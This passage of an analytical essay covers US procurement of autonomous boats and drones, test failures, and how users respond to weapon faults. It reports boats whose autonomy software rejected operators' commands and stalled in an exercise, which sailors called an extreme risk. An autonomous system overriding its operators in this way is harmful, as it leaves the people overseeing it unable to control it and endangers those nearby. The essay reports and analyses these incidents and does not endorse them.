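In the United States, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. The demand came from leaders planning for a war in the Pacific, and the main measures of success were the number of systems and the deadline. According to press reports, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds by August 2025, and it moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command.

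This effort included autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California in July, one boat stalled and another ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software.

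The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running Anduril software had stopped during an exercise after the software rejected their operators' commands and went into a safe mode. This endangered everyone nearby because a stationary boat is a hazard to other vessels, although stopping when in doubt is normally a good design and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for something similar. Sailors wrote in a report that the fault posed an extreme risk to the force and could lead to deaths.

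The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on the incidents. L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software and had a contract paused after the collision, said it stood behind the safety of its product. Anduril said that it tests constantly, fails often and refines its products in response, and that the purpose of testing is to find failures.

Anduril's argument is sound but incomplete. Reliability growth, which the Pentagon neglected in the 1990s, depends on early failures, and a test series without failures may only mean that the tests were too easy. It also matters that nobody died and that the faults appeared in tests off California rather than in combat in the Taiwan Strait.

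But the argument depends on repairing faults before the fleet is built. Reuters found that BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, under Navy commitments of at least $160 million. Faults discovered at that stage are in boats the Navy has already bought, although software updates can fix some of those faults. People on a support boat also face risks that a company's engineers at their desks do not, so "failing often" needs limits on where failures happen.

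### Drones that American units can choose

Hegseth moved American buying closer to the Ukrainian model. In a July 2025 memorandum on "drone dominance", he told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and gave colonels and Navy captains the authority to buy them. A four-round programme of about $1 billion followed. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last, while cutting suppliers from twelve to five. In the first trials, which began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026, military operators flew and evaluated drones from 25 invited companies.

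Having operators fly the drones is a better test than a company's demonstration, and it should expose drones that break often or are hard to steer. Unlike crews buying in the Ukrainian market, however, operators in Georgia judge a drone over a few weeks, without an enemy who adapts his jamming, and most will not depend on that drone afterwards. A Ukrainian crew that finds a bad batch can spend its next points elsewhere. The planned prices also require suppliers to cut costs by more than half. The Pentagon will need its own checks to learn whether the savings come from larger production runs or from cheaper batteries and fuses.

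The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers found that Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024. The soldiers made that decision without a test office or a formal finding.

### Which failures users price

These cases suggest that users respond to failures that happen often, are obvious immediately and harm them, but may not respond to failures that are rare, delayed or borne by others. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. Ukrainian crews doubted AI guidance that lost moving vehicles, queued for dependable cables and stopped using the Altius. American sailors put their warning in writing when boats stopped in their path. The sailors' case goes a little beyond this pattern because they objected to deaths that had not yet happened, though they could easily picture those deaths and would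 have been among those killed.

Published accounts of the points scheme mention no penalty for a misidentified target, but this doesn't show that crews are indifferent to such errors. They may still avoid these strikes out of conscience or fear of punishment, and the war-college officers in Lushenko's survey marked systems down more for civilian deaths than for anything else. Crews' drone purchases would not reveal such a concern, because a crew that dislikes a module for picking wrong targets and a crew that dislikes it for missing would both stop buying it.

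Footage from January 2024, described by the Institute for the Study of War, shows a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and strike a pile of debris. Its operators lost a drone and missed their target, so they had good reason to demand better software. Their loss would have been the same if the drone had hit an occupied house. As long as missing the target and hitting the wrong thing have the same cause, crews who press for fewer misses also protect the people in the house. Pressing for fewer misses doesn't protect civilians when software selects the wrong target by itself, such as a farmer's truck, and hits it accurately.
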